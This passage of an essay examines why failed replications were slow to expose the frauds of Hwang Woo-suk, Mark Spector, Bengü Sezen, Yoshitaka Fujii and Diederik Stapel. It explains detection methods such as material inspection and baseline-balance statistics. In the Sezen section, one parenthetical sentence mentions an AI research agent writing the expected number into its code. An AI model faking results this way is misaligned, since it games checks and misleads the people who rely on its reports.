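Other well-known groups had not started. Harvard's scientists began their experiments only in June 2006, after more than two years of review by eight boards, according to Harvard Magazine's *Therapeutic Cloning Research Approved* (2006). Even then, a shortage of eggs delayed Kevin Eggan, one of the Harvard researchers, for a full year, according to MIT Technology Review (2007). American fertility clinics paid women thousands of dollars for their eggs, but research programmes did not. Begley reports that Eggan described visiting patient groups and even knitting circles in search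 of donors, with little success. The University of California, San Francisco, also announced studies in 2006 and said that only a "handful" of other laboratories in the world were pursuing the same work (UCSF, 2006).

Curt Civin, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, suggested that some laboratories might have failed to replicate Hwang's work and kept quiet to avoid admitting that the South Koreans were better at it. His comments appeared in a news report quoted by ROK Drop's *Chopsticks Skills Responsible for Labs Not Duplicating Hwang’s Expirements?*, a blog post written as the scandal broke. But Civin was guessing, and he named no laboratory. His colleague John Gearhart said replications were lacking because Hwang had not shared enough detail and few laboratories had permission to do the work.

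None of these accounts mentions a laboratory outside Korea that attempted the whole procedure on a comparable number of eggs before December 2005 and then said it had failed. Contrary to the usual account, then, Hwang's work went unreplicated mainly because almost nobody could try. In *Human embryo cloning, stem cell research--and journalism--in Korea*, the science journalist Tabitha Powledge writes that without the journalists who exposed Hwang, frustrated researchers "would still be trying to replicate" his successes. This is an overstatement, because most of them had not yet begun to try.

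Even a determined attempt would have struggled to contradict the first paper. Suppose that every egg has the same independent chance p of yielding a line. The chance that a laboratory gets no line at all from n eggs is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Hwang's 2004 figures make p equal to 1/242. A laboratory as good as his would therefore get nothing from 36 eggs about 86% of the time. It would need roughly 720 eggs before a complete failure became a 5% event, and at the yield of Hwang's volunteers that means nearly 50 women. (Mouse cells are much easier to come by, which is one reason other laboratories could respond so quickly to the STAP stem cells announced in Japan in 2014.)

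The second paper was far easier to test. With p equal to 11/185, about 49 eggs would be enough, which three or four women could donate. But that calculation holds only if the replicators were as skilled as Hwang's team, which few people were prepared to assume. The paper was also discredited within seven months, before anyone starting from scratch was likely to have approval, donors and a result.

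### Steel chopsticks

Hwang himself offered manual skill as an explanation. In May 2005, the Associated Press repeated his recent remark to the journal *Nature Medicine* that "this work can be done much better in Oriental hands." He explained that Koreans can pick up slippery corn or rice with steel chopsticks. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Korean Dexterity Key to Cloning Advance?* (2005) reposted the story. But in early June, he told The Washington Times (2005) that chopsticks were "one very small factor" and gave more credit to diligence.

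The modest version did not catch on. In October the online magazine Slate attributed to Hwang what it called the Chopstick Theory of Scientific Supremacy. Bioethics Today's *The Seoul of Clones* quotes the passage, in which the theory even covers competitors elsewhere in Asia, whose wooden chopsticks are thicker and easier to grip.

More eminent people also praised the team's skill. In the news report that quotes Civin, Thomas Cech, a Nobel laureate who headed the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research funder, said visitors to Seoul had watched the team handle cells and found them "really extraordinarily dexterous and skilled technically." He added that scientists who could not get such experiments to work might conclude that their failure was unsurprising, because the Koreans were so much better at it. This is the virtuoso defence that protected Schön. In Hwang's case,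 it was available before there were many failures to explain.

Some of the laboratory's skill was real. *Making matters of fraud* (Park, 2020), a historian's study of the case, describes a laboratory that collected about six hundred eggs a day from cows, pigs and dogs. Researchers worked without weekends or holidays at a dozen stations equipped for moving nuclei between eggs. Hwang chose what visitors saw. They watched people manipulate animal eggs very well, but they never saw the facility for human stem cells and had to imagine what happened there.

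The closest thing to an outside test was done with monkeys at the University of Pittsburgh. Gerald Schatten, a developmental biologist there, had repeatedly failed to clone monkeys and had told a US presidential council in 2002 that primate cloning would not happen "in our lifetimes." After he met Hwang in December 2003, researchers from Seoul came to work with his team. One of them was an expert in the "squish" technique, in which the researcher gently presses the nucleus out through a small hole in the egg instead of sucking it out. With her help, the team made 135 cloned monkey embryos and transferred them into 25 females, none of which became pregnant.

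But some embryos had reached the blastocyst stage, from which stem cells can be taken. Schatten's team wrote in December 2004 that Hwang's findings had "dramatically accelerated" research on cloned stem cells. The result was reasonable evidence that squeezing worked better than sucking, but not that anyone in Seoul had grown a human stem cell line. Hwang had sent no human stem cells to Pittsburgh to be examined. Schatten nevertheless became senior author of the 2005 paper, and Lanza thought Schatten's name discouraged closer scrutiny.

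### The insider and the television programme

Ryu Young-joon, a physician, led the human stem cell team in Hwang's laboratory and was second author of the 2004 paper. He kept records of how many eggs arrived, who used them and what data came out. He left at the end of 2003, unhappy with the laboratory's rigour and ethics, and by late 2004 he had contacted a Korean civic group that was asking how Hwang obtained his eggs.

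In the spring of 2005 Ryu learned that Hwang was about to report eleven new stem cell lines made from fewer than two hundred eggs. He did not believe it. Park explains that only one relatively inexperienced researcher remained from the old team. Ryu and his wife had left, two colleagues were in Pittsburgh and another had joined a medical school. Ryu also knew how long it took to make even a single line. He then heard that Hwang planned to try the cells on patients, including a ten-year-old boy from whom Ryu had taken a tissue sample. On 1 June he contacted a producer at *PD Notebook*, an investigative programme on the Korean broadcaster MBC.

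Ryu had no proof at this point. Like a scientist who had failed to replicate the work, he was judging whether it was feasible. But outsiders attributed Hwang's success to his skilled staff, and Ryu knew that most of them had left.

Schatten had a similar clue in January 2005, when he heard that contamination had killed several of the lines. He and Hwang still submitted the paper on 15 March. Investigators at Pittsburgh later said that he should have asked whether there had been enough time to grow and analyse replacements.

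The producers spent months learning the biology and eventually had 15 of Hwang's samples tested. The Korea Times' *MBC Proposes Joint Probe With Hwang* (2005) reports that MBC said the results suggested the 2005 paper could be false. The agency that ran the tests replied that the samples were in too poor a condition to give a definite answer, so even direct inspection of the material did not settle the question at first.

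The scandal therefore broke over ethics. On 12 November Schatten ended the collaboration, saying that Hwang had misled him about the source of the eggs. *PD Notebook* then broadcast a report that Hwang had used eggs from his own junior researchers, and on 24 November he apologised and resigned from his official positions. The *Sun Journal* reported that *Science* still saw no reason to think the main finding fraudulent. Park argues that the fraud might never have come out without the dispute over eggs. This is plausible, since the dispute drove away Hwang's most useful ally and put his laboratory under scrutiny.

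The public mostly took Hwang's side. The Los Angeles Times article *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers* reports that MBC received more than 500,000 angry emails. Other news organisations accused the producers of threatening witnesses, and MBC apologised, suspended them and took the programme off the air before it could air its evidence about the stem cells. Ryu lost his hospital job after his identity leaked. On the night of 4 December, the suspended producers were in a bar debating whether to give their material to other journalists.

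### Photographs and DNA traces

Early the next morning an anonymous user of BRIC, a website for Korean biologists, pointed out duplicated photographs in Hwang's work. Heise's *Korean Cloning Hero Deconstructed Online* describes what users found over the following days. Many of the pictures in the 2005 paper that supposedly showed eleven stem cell lines showed the same two lines. Another user found that the 2004 paper's photograph of the cloned cells matched a photograph of ordinary stem cells that other researchers had published, and he asked why anyone who had made the world's first cloned stem cells would photograph something else.

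On 7 December a second kind of evidence, from DNA fingerprints, appeared on the site. A DNA fingerprint is a graph whose peaks mark the lengths of certain stretches of a person's DNA. A cloned line and its patient should have peaks in the same places. But Center for Genetics and Society's *New Criticism Rages Over South Korean Cell Research* explains that the heights of the peaks and the background noise will normally differ. In the 2005 paper several pairs of graphs appeared identical, the same flaw that had exposed Schön. Referees at *Science* had demanded the fingerprints to rule out a mix-up of cells, just as a journal's referees had asked for one of Schön's duplicated data sets.

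In remarks quoted by The Varsitarian, a spokeswoman for the university's investigators later said the team had obtained its matches by dividing a patient's own body cells between two test tubes and submitting one as the patient's cells and the other as the clone's.

The defence then collapsed quickly. On 12 December Schatten asked *Science* to remove his name from the paper, and a few days later a co-author at a Seoul fertility hospital said that nine of the eleven lines were fabricated. MBC broadcast its full findings on 15 December.

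### What the university found

Seoul National University's investigators could examine the notebooks and cells and question the staff. In an interim report on 23 December, they concluded that only two of the eleven lines had existed when Hwang submitted the paper (McCook, *Hwang faked results, says panel*). By the end of the month they had tested those two lines. According to BioEd Online, the cells matched embryos made by ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), not any of the patients.

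The final report, in January 2006, also discredited the 2004 line, whose DNA did not match that of its supposed donor. According to the committee, as Oransky reports in *All Hwang human cloning work fraudulent*, an egg that still had its own nucleus had fused with a polar body, a tiny cell that an egg sheds as it matures, and had begun to develop by parthenogenesis. Sugaya had been right to worry about an honest mistake, but the team had also fabricated the DNA evidence that seemed to rule one out. According to the part of the report reprinted by Bioethics Today, the team treated the first small colony of cells as an established line, and the committee found no record of the further tests needed to justify this.

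It was harder to determine who was responsible for what. Kim Sun-jong, the junior researcher who had remained from Ryu's team, confessed to making photographs of two lines look like eleven at Hwang's explicit direction. He also confessed to mixing IVF cells from the fertility hospital with those from Hwang's laboratory, which Hwang had not specifically ordered. Hwang may therefore have believed that he had two genuine lines while knowing that he did not have eleven. In 2014 the Supreme Court upheld Hwang's suspended prison sentence for embezzlement and ethical violations. Park reports that Kim was the only person the courts found guilty over the scientific fraud itself.

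Hwang had reported 427 eggs across the two papers, but the committee counted 2,061 from 129 women, collected at four hospitals between November 2002 and November 2005, according to BioWorld. Laboratory notes for the second paper showed at least 273 eggs, where Hwang had claimed 185. *Picking Up the Pieces After Hwang* (Vogel, 2006) cites a slightly later count of more than 2,200 in total.

At the success rate of the 2004 paper, 2,061 eggs should have produced eight or nine cloned lines. Some of the eggs may have gone to other uses, but Hwang's team still had no cloned lines. The largest known failure to obtain cloned human stem cells before December 2005 took place in Hwang's own laboratory, which had more eggs than any other and widely admired technicians. If other researchers had known about this failure, they could hardly have blamed it on poor technique or a shortage of donors.

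### A genuine dog and a later success

In August 2005 Hwang's team had also announced Snuppy, an Afghan hound that it called the first cloned dog. *Nature* had published the Snuppy paper, and it commissioned independent tests after the fraud came out. Elaine Ostrander and Heidi Parker of the US National Human Genome Research Institute compared Snuppy with Tai, the dog whose cell had supplied the nucleus. The two dogs' nuclear DNA was identical at all 16 markers tested.

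Someone could have faked that match by dividing one dog's blood between two tubes, much as the team had done with its patients' cells. So Ostrander and Parker also tested the DNA in the mitochondria, small cell structures that carry their own DNA. A clone gets nearly all its mitochondria from the egg, and Snuppy's egg had come from a different dog than the one cloned. They found 12 differences between the two samples, which ruled out both a single divided sample and twins from one embryo. The university's tests also showed that Snuppy was a clone.

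These inspections examined the original animals, so they settled the question without anyone having to clone another dog. A failed replication could have been badly misleading. A laboratory that tried and failed to clone a dog would have had much the same grounds for suspecting Hwang as one that failed with human cells, even though his dog was a real clone.

Other groups later did what Hwang had claimed to do with human cells. In 2013 a group in Oregon derived human stem cells by nuclear transfer. A scientist quoted in Pacific Standard's *Dolly the Human* said the group had succeeded "where many other groups failed, including mine." *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells Can Produce Somatic Cell Nuclear* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reported that a Korean team had also done it, using frozen eggs and cells from umbilical cord blood.

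If Ryu had kept quiet and the photographs had been better, some of the groups that failed before 2013 might well have blamed their own technique. The Oregon result could then have passed for confirmation of Hwang's work. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, quoted by Powledge, suggested that Hwang may have been counting on another researcher to succeed, so that his own laboratory could adopt the method and begin to do what it claimed to have done already. Caplan was speculating about motive, but the plan was not absurd, because most biologists expected human cloning to work sooner or later.

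In January 2006, supporters outside the university were still demanding that Hwang be given six months to prove his techniques worked. Success would have given him his first genuine cloned human line, but the photographs in the 2005 paper would still have been of two lines passed off as eleven.

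## Mark Spector and Bengü Sezen: experiments that worked only in one person's hands

Most of the physicists who could not make Schön's transistors worked far from Bell Labs, and biologists without human eggs could not attempt Hwang's experiment at all. Distance explains much less about why failed replications did not quickly expose two graduate students, Mark Spector and Bengü Sezen. In 1981 Spector, a biochemist at Cornell University, seemed to have worked out how a virus turns a cell cancerous. Two decades later Sezen, a chemist at Columbia University, reported new reactions for building carbon compounds. The people who had trouble repeating their results included a collaborator of Spector's at Cornell and other members of Sezen's research group, who could ask Spector or Sezen for help.

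That help made failures harder to interpret, because someone who has faked a result may also be able to fake its replication. The evidence that exposed Spector came from material he had already used, and others could examine it without being skilled at his experiments.

### A chain of enzymes from a virus to a tumour

Healthy cells with enough oxygen usually break glucose down completely. Most tumour cells turn much of it into lactate instead, even when oxygen is plentiful. Efraim Racker, the eminent biochemist who supervised Spector, had studied this difference decades earlier. He and two colleagues had shown, in extracts from tumour cells, that glycolysis (the first stage in breaking down glucose) needs a steady supply of ADP and phosphate. Enzymes called ATPases produce both by splitting ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Racker suspected that one of these ATPases was overactive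 in tumour cells.

When Spector arrived in 1980, his task was to purify the sodium-potassium pump from the membranes of tumour cells. This enzyme, an ATPase, uses ATP to push sodium out of the cell and bring potassium in. He succeeded quickly, then reported a series of further enzymes that controlled it. *Efraim Racker* (Schatz, 1996), a memoir by a former colleague, describes the resulting theory. According to the theory, a tumour gene carries the instructions for a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to other proteins. This kinase switches on a second kinase by attaching phosphate to it, the second switches on a third in the same way, and the last in the chain attaches phosphate to part of the pump. The altered pump uses more ATP to do the same work, which releases more ADP and phosphate and speeds up glycolysis.

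Spector then made the "kinase cascade" famous by announcing that its first kinase resembled a protein produced by the Rous sarcoma virus, which causes tumours in chickens. A known cancer virus now seemed to explain the odd metabolism of tumours through a chain of enzymes that biochemists could purify one by one. According to Allchin's encyclopaedia biography *Racker, Efraim*, the model caused great excitement at a meeting of tumour virologists in May 1981, and Racker and Spector published it in *Science* on 17 July.

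Racker had particular reason to welcome the theory, because it confirmed his old suspicion about ATPases. Schatz writes that Racker's long career seemed to be heading for "a triumphant finale". Wiley (2008), in *My favorite fraud*, concluded from the Spector affair that self-delusion is probably a greater danger in the laboratory than fraud. The two can also work together. Racker fabricated nothing, but he had waited some twenty years for roughly this answer, and a supervisor in that position is less likely to ask for another control.

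### Why colleagues took difficulty for skill

Time's *The latest research scandal raises some ugly questions* describes a "golden touch" that let Spector finish experiments in days when other people took weeks or months. He had applied to Cornell with strong recommendations, and his early success seemed to confirm them. Richard McCarty, who chaired the biochemistry department, told Bloche (1981), in *Cornell Researcher Quits Over False Cancer Data*, that nobody questions a person with "an absolutely brilliant mind". He added that the department did question Spector, but a year and a half late.

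This resembles the "magic hands" that physicists attributed to Schön, but Spector's colleagues were better placed to judge because they could watch him work and knew the field's methods well. However, their knowledge of the field also gave them good reason to excuse an experiment that only one person could do.

Racker's own group had experienced a famous example. In the late 1950s his colleague Maynard Pullman was trying to find the enzymes that make ATP in mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. Pullman and a student, Harvey Penefsky, shook fragments of mitochondria with tiny glass beads until the fragments could no longer make ATP. Adding back the liquid left over from this treatment restored the ability only some of the time. The project seemed stuck until Pullman, varying one condition after another, found that the liquid worked nearly every time if he stored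 it at room temperature. Biochemists routinely chill enzymes to preserve them, but cold destroyed this one. The enzyme was a central part of the machinery that makes ATP, and its discovery made the group's reputation.

Anyone who had worked with Racker could learn from this story that an erratic experiment may reflect a real effect, and that a patient and gifted experimenter will find the missing condition. That was a fair lesson, but Schatz recalls that the same group went on to report other factors whose effects were small and often irreproducible, and that these later proved to be impure mixtures. Neither story involved dishonesty. A Cornell biochemist who failed to repeat Spector's work could suspect a hidden condition or a contaminated sample before having to consider whether Spector had faked anything.

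### Iodine where there should have been phosphorus

Volker Vogt, a Cornell biochemistry professor, was collaborating with Spector on some of the cancer experiments, but he and his student had trouble reproducing Spector's results. One week after the *Science* paper appeared, Vogt went to Racker with more to report than failed experiments, because he and the student had obtained some of Spector's original gels.

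An electric current can pull a mixture of proteins through a gel, which is a thin slab of jelly. Small proteins travel further than large ones, so the mixture separates into bands. To test whether a kinase attaches phosphate to a particular protein, a researcher supplies the kinase with phosphate containing radioactive phosphorus. If the kinase attaches it, the protein becomes radioactive. The researcher then runs the mixture through a gel and lays photographic film against it. Radioactive bands darken the film. A dark band at the right position for the pump's subunit, for example, would suggest that the kinase had attached phosphate to it.

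The film shows where the radioactivity is, but not which element produced it. A biochemist can easily attach radioactive iodine to a protein without a kinase. So someone who wanted a band at a certain position could label a protein of the right size with iodine and run it through the gel, and the film would look just like one from a successful experiment.

The radioactive label on Spector's gels was iodine, not the phosphorus-32 that biochemists typically used for such experiments. Allchin calls this the first substantive clue that anyone had doctored the results, and points out that the films used for analysis would not have shown the manipulation. The gel itself did, because phosphorus-32 emits energetic electrons while the common radioactive forms of iodine emit gamma rays, and a suitable detector can tell them apart in minutes.

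Vogt's finding showed that these gels could not be what Spector had said they were. Poor technique might have produced no band, or a faint one in the wrong place, but no difference in skill could explain iodine in place of phosphorus. The finding did not by itself establish who had added the iodine or whether the kinase cascade existed.

Racker and Vogt confronted Spector, and Racker then personally supervised a new round of replications. Some of the original results seemed partly confirmed and others did not. If Racker had started with these replications, without knowing about the iodine, he could reasonably have concluded that the theory was partly sound and needed more work.

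By September Racker had dismissed Spector from the laboratory. Spector denied wrongdoing, but he withdrew his doctoral thesis, which the university had already approved, and left Cornell. Racker led his co-authors in retracting the suspect papers and offered to resign from his committees until the matter was settled. McCarty thought perhaps 90% of the work was false. Vogt expected repeating it all to take a long time because, as he told Bloche, "It's difficult to repeat results that are in part correct."

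Vogt's remark points to a problem with using replication to sort out a fraud afterward. With some true results mixed in among the false ones, each step of Spector's cascade needed its own test, whereas if everything he reported had been false, a few careful experiments would have come out negative and the field could have moved on. An early success would also have given undeserved credibility to the steps nobody had checked yet. *Time* was still reporting that important aspects of the work might turn out to be true.

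Accounts from 1981 give failed replication more credit for exposing Spector than Allchin does. *Time* says that such a failure "led to Spector's downfall", and Bloche reports McCarty's view that suspicion began when other research consistently contradicted the published results. They are probably right about the suspicion, since Vogt had reason to examine the gels because he could not get the experiments to work. But he and his student had met those problems earlier, while Spector's reputation was still growing, and they got Racker to act against Spector only once they had the gels. Without the gels, people would have assumed that Vogt, like other good biochemists before him, lacked Spector's skill.

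### The Columbia reactions

Sezen worked on a long-standing problem in organic chemistry. Organic molecules contain many carbon-hydrogen bonds, and most are hard to break selectively. To attach a new group at one carbon atom, a chemist usually has to put something more reactive there first, such as a bromine atom, and then replace it. Each extra step takes time and material. With a catalyst that attached the new group directly at one chosen carbon-hydrogen bond, chemists could make drugs and other complicated molecules in fewer steps. Sezen reported catalytic reactions of this general kind.

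Sezen had joined the Columbia chemist Dalibor Sames's group in 2000. Enago's *Graduate Student Fraud*, a blog post from a company that sells editing services, says that she co-authored six papers and that doubts about reproducibility arose as early as 2002. Sames had assigned some other students to follow up parts of her work, and they could not get the results she reported.

These students were in a worse position than Natelson, who ran his own laboratory and could put the polythiophene transistor aside. Their supervisor had chosen the project, and his name was on the papers they were failing to confirm. Sezen also had published results, so anyone comparing their records would at first have thought that she was productive and the students were struggling.

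Chemists rely on nuclear magnetic resonance, or NMR, to show what they have made. The instrument places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies to which certain atoms respond. Those frequencies depend on each atom's surroundings in the molecule, so a chemist can match the pattern of peaks in the spectrum to a structure. Leftover ingredients and by-products also produce peaks. Scientific American's *What about Dalibor Sames?* lists experiments Sezen never did, molecules she never built and NMR spectra she made partly with correction fluid. This crude method works on a printed spectrum because the fluid covers unwanted peaks.

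A faked spectrum deceives a paper's readers, but a colleague who runs the reaction will still find no product in the flask. Sames came to believe that Sezen had interfered with the flasks as well. Moiers reports Sames's claim that she had either fabricated data or "spiked reactants" in the carbon-hydrogen experiments in *Dear Jordan*, an advice column on research ethics written during Columbia's inquiry. Spiking means secretly adding a substance, such as the expected product made another way, so that a later test will find it.

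A spiked reaction can get past a perfectly honest replicator. Suppose that a student mixes the ingredients, leaves the flask stirring overnight and finds the product there in the morning. The student's NMR spectrum will be genuine, and so will the notebook entry. Running the analysis again, more carefully, would only confirm that the product is present. (An AI research agent that writes the expected number into its code creates a similar problem for anyone who merely reruns the code.)

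To detect spiking, a chemist needs an experiment in which an honest reaction and a spiked one would give different results. One way is to leave out a starting material whose atoms end up in the product, without telling the suspect. The reaction cannot run without it, so any product in the flask must have come from somewhere else. Leaving out the catalyst is less conclusive, because another reagent may contain enough of the right metal for the reaction to run anyway. Alternatively, the chemist can use a starting material labelled with a rare isotope of carbon or hydrogen, since only product formed in the flask will carry the label. Keeping the reaction in a locked room would also help, but it would show only that the reaction fails when the suspect stays away, which a believer could still attribute to technique.

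In 2010, the US Office of Research Integrity published 21 findings of scientific misconduct against Sezen, based on Columbia's investigation and further analysis by the Office. It found that she had "knowingly and intentionally" falsified and fabricated data, and had plagiarised data in one instance. According to the Embassy of Good Science's *Former Columbia University Graduate Student Engaged in 21 Instances of Research Misconduct*, the findings covered three papers and her doctoral thesis. That summary concerns reported data and does not mention spiked flasks. The case that she faked her own results is therefore much stronger than the claim that she made other people's experiments appear to work.

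*Scientific American* argues that Sezen could not have done this alone, since she was a trainee under Sames's supervision. There is no evidence here that anyone else knew of the fabrication, but Sames decided who would follow up the work and how to interpret their failures. Students who could not repeat it had limited means of checking Sezen's records without his backing.

### When the original researcher helps

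Racker's rule was that a researcher whose findings conflicted with someone else's should contact them and settle the matter "by collaborative experiments rather than by polemics." When he and Britton Chance, another leading biochemist, disagreed about the order of certain steps in the production of cellular energy, Racker went with a student to Chance's laboratory, where further tests resolved the dispute. Schatz says that competing laboratories in the field usually resolved discrepancies this way.

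This is good advice among honest scientists because it can help pass on tacit knowledge. But it also gives a forger access to the experiment that is supposed to test the forgery. The original researcher may offer to prepare the key enzyme, run the gel or look after the flask overnight, and the offer won't seem strange because colleagues often help each other with difficult techniques.

When an experiment works only with its originator in the room, the success is about as likely if the technique requires rare skill as if the originator is faking it, so it should not change anyone's opinion of the originator. In practice, people count it as confirmation and reinterpret the failed attempts. If five students have tried a reaction and none has succeeded, the reaction is in doubt. If a sixth then succeeds with the originator's help, people start to suspect that the first five were careless, and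 they will suspect the same of the next person who fails. One false success can lead people to discount several genuine failures, so it may protect a fraud for longer than any single failure threatens it.

Colleagues can observe one difference between real skill and fakery, which is that skill can usually be taught. With enough practice, a learner should be able to do the experiment alone and eventually teach it to someone else. If nobody can do it unaided after months of instruction, the claim that it only takes skill becomes steadily less believable. But this test is slow, and a forger can prolong it by suggesting another adjustment, as Schön did with his correspondents.

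Racker had uncovered an earlier fabrication in the 1960s. George Webster, who worked with the laboratory of Racker's rival David Green at the University of Wisconsin, claimed to have found a high-energy substance that helps cells make ATP. Biochemists had hunted for such an intermediate for years, but they never found it because cells use a difference in proton concentration across a membrane instead. Racker tried to replicate the findings and at first noticed only errors in how Webster had measured ATP. He and two colleagues then went to Green's laboratory and followed Webster's methods on samples they had prepared themselves, but the experiments failed again. Racker asked to see Webster's notebooks, and Webster admitted that he had fabricated the data.

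The visitors brought their own samples, so they weren't relying on Webster's help to get a positive result. They also used his methods in his own lab, so a failure couldn't be blamed on a lack of the right equipment. Even then, Racker had to ask for the notebooks. He was checking a rival's claim that conflicted with his own findings, which must have made it easier to ask. In Spector's case, Racker was the senior author and had hoped for the results they got.

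Like the DNA tests on Snuppy, Vogt's test of the gels was an inspection of the original material rather than a replication. A replication would have depended on whether Vogt could get a difficult reaction to work, and Spector could have explained a failure or helped to produce a success. Once Vogt had the gels, Spector could no longer influence the result. Biochemists elsewhere could have spent years failing to repeat the published work without learning about the iodine, because *Science* had printed pictures of the gels and the gels themselves were in Ithaca.

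## Yoshitaka Fujii and Diederik Stapel: contrary results that changed nothing

Vogt had Spector's gels and could find out what was on them, but critics of the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii had only his published numbers. In April 2000, three German anaesthetists, Peter Kranke, Christian Apfel and Norbert Roewer, pointed out in a leading journal that those numbers were suspiciously neat, but Fujii went on working for nearly twelve more years. During the same period, some psychologists who tried to repeat Diederik Stapel's experiments got contrary results, but few people heard about those results.

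### One group against everybody else

Many patients feel sick or vomit after an operation. Granisetron can prevent this by blocking certain receptors for serotonin, a chemical messenger. Fujii published dozens of randomised trials of granisetron and rival drugs. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug, a placebo or another treatment, then count how many in each group fall ill. They often express the result as a relative risk, the proportion of patients who feel sick with the drug divided by the proportion who feel sick without it. A relative risk of 0.5 means the drug halves the risk.

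One trial that disagrees with another proves little, since the two hospitals may have had different patients, operations and doses. A meta-analysis pools many trials and gives more weight to the precise ones. If one group has published enough trials, a reviewer can pool them separately and compare the result with the pooled result from all other hospitals. The other hospitals' trials serve as a large set of replications, even though nobody ran them to check Fujii's work.

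Kranke, Apfel and colleagues (2000) called Fujii's data "incredibly nice" in *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting by Fujii*. They had noticed an unusual distribution of headaches, a possible side effect of granisetron, according to the anaesthetist Carlisle (2012) in *A meta-analysis of prevention of postoperative nausea and vomiting*. In many of Fujii's trials, the same number of patients had headaches in each group.

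A single match of this kind can easily happen by chance. Suppose that a drug has no effect on headaches, and that a trial has two groups of 30 patients who each have a 10% chance of a headache. The two groups will have exactly the same number of headaches about 17% of the time. But ten such trials would all match only about once in 40 million attempts.

In 2001 Kranke's group calculated how the apparent benefit of granisetron changed when they left out Fujii's trials. Carlisle later did the same with more trials and more drugs. His figures for nausea show how far apart the two sets of results were:

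| Granisetron against control, nausea | Other authors | Fujii |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 16 | 28 |
| Patients | 2,293 | 2,407 |
| Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.54–0.77) | 0.40 (0.32–0.49) |
| Scatter between trials, Q | 43.6 | 19.0 |
| Scatter expected from chance alone | 15 | 27 |
| I² | 65.6% | 0% |

In other people's hands the drug cut the risk of nausea by about a third, and in Fujii's by 60%. The lower rows concern how much the trials in each set disagreed among themselves. Q adds up the distance of each trial from the pooled result, measured against that trial's own margin of error. If chance were the only source of disagreement, Q would on average equal the number of trials minus one. I² is the share of the scatter that chance does not explain:

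I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of trials, and reviewers set I² to zero when the formula gives a negative number. Results from trials at different hospitals nearly always vary by more than chance would produce, because the hospitals themselves differ.

One group using one method on similar patients ought to get consistent results, which explains some of the gap. A Q of 19 is also unremarkable on its own, since chance would produce a value at least that low about 13% of the time. But even perfectly matched trials should scatter by more than the average amount, and so have an I² above zero, in nearly half of all comparisons. Carlisle's table covers 19 combinations of drug and outcome for which both Fujii and other researchers had trials. I² was zero in 15 of them for Fujii's trials and in one for everyone else's. The combinations overlap, because patients who vomit have often felt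 sick as well, so their probabilities can't be multiplied as if they were independent. Still, Carlisle had reason to call the lack of variation "very striking".

In Fujii's trials, granisetron worked much better with a second anti-nausea drug than alone. Carlisle found no such synergy in other researchers' trials, and for some drugs he found a degree of antagonism. A doctor who relied on Fujii's results might therefore have given patients an extra drug, expecting a benefit that only Fujii had reported.

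### After the letter

*Anesthesia & Analgesia* printed the letter with a reply from Fujii, and both it and other journals kept publishing his work. Carlisle's list of trials has labels up to "Fujii 2001g", which suggests at least seven trials from 2001 alone.

The phrase "incredibly nice" may have been part of the trouble, because an editor could read it as an accusation or as a slightly sarcastic compliment. The evidence was also statistical, so it showed that something was wrong with a body of work without identifying an invented patient or an altered page. To learn more, an editor would have had to ask a Japanese hospital for its records, whereas printing the letter and the reply seemed fair to both sides.

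The number of trials Fujii published also protected him. He had written most of the granisetron trials, so his results strongly influenced the average against which people judged new ones. Pooling all 44 trials in the table gives a relative risk of 0.49. An honest hospital's result of 0.64 would have looked slightly disappointing, though it was typical for everyone except Fujii.

Toho University in Tokyo dismissed Fujii in February 2012 over clinical studies that lacked ethics committee approval, which left open whether his data were real. Meanwhile, Carlisle published an analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials, and 23 editors-in-chief publicly asked Fujii's employers to determine whether the data were authentic. In June, a committee of the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists examined 212 of his papers and judged 172 fraudulent. Stroebe and Hewstone (2013), in *Social psychology is primed but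 not suspect*, named him as the record holder for fraudulent articles.

### Groups that were too alike

Carlisle's analysis of the 168 trials used the tables of patients' ages, weights and heights in each group before treatment. Nearly every report of a randomised trial begins with such a table, but most readers skip it. Since chance alone decides who goes into which group, the averages should differ a little, and statisticians can calculate by how much.

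Suppose that each group has n patients and that their ages have a standard deviation of s years. The typical size of the difference between the two average ages, known as its standard error, is:

s × √(2 / n)

With 30 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 12 years, the standard error of the difference in average age is 3.1 years. Dividing the actual difference by the standard error gives a score. Over many honest trials, these scores should form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with about a third of them above 1 or below -1. In this example, the two average ages would be within half a year of each other only about 13% of the time. A researcher who reports groups that close in trial after trial has either been extraordinarily lucky or not divided real patients at random.

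People who invent data tend to make the groups too similar, because similar groups make a trial look well run. Carlisle concluded that the distributions in Fujii's trials were too unusual to have come from random sampling, and that reviewers should exclude his data from any meta-analysis.

The excuses offered for the earlier comparison don't apply to this test. Unusual patients or a better way of giving the drug might explain why granisetron worked so well for Fujii, but neither would explain why, before anyone had taken a dose, his groups differed less than they usually would by chance.

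The test can still mislead if applied carelessly. Some trials deliberately balance their groups by age or sex, and published averages are rounded. Weight and height are also correlated, so they aren't independent evidence. A more sophisticated forger could pass the test by having a computer draw random patients from a realistic distribution. Fujii's data failed the test across a very large number of trials, so an innocent quirk in one or two would hardly matter.

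### A colleague who supplied the data

Anyone with a library card could have compared Fujii with his rivals. Stapel's critics had much less to go on.

Stapel, a professor at Tilburg University and dean of its social science faculty, was known for findings such as that people have better table manners when wine glasses are present. Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse* (2011) summarises how he worked, drawing on the interim report of the committee that Tilburg appointed after his exposure. He would design a study with a student or colleague to test their idea, then offer to carry it out himself or through an assistant they did not know. Later he gave them a file of processed data, often entirely invented, which they analysed in good faith. Many collaborators regarded this as a service. When one student kept asking for the raw data, Stapel accused the student of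 questioning his ability and experience as a renowned professor.

Under this arrangement, his co-authors did genuine work on data they had not seen anyone collect, so rerunning their analysis would not have raised suspicion.

### Failed attempts that stayed private

The interim report also says that people who tried and failed to repeat Stapel's results accepted that they had failed "because they lacked [his] skill". Colleagues told him that his data were "too good to be true" and meant it as praise, much as an editor might have taken "incredibly nice".

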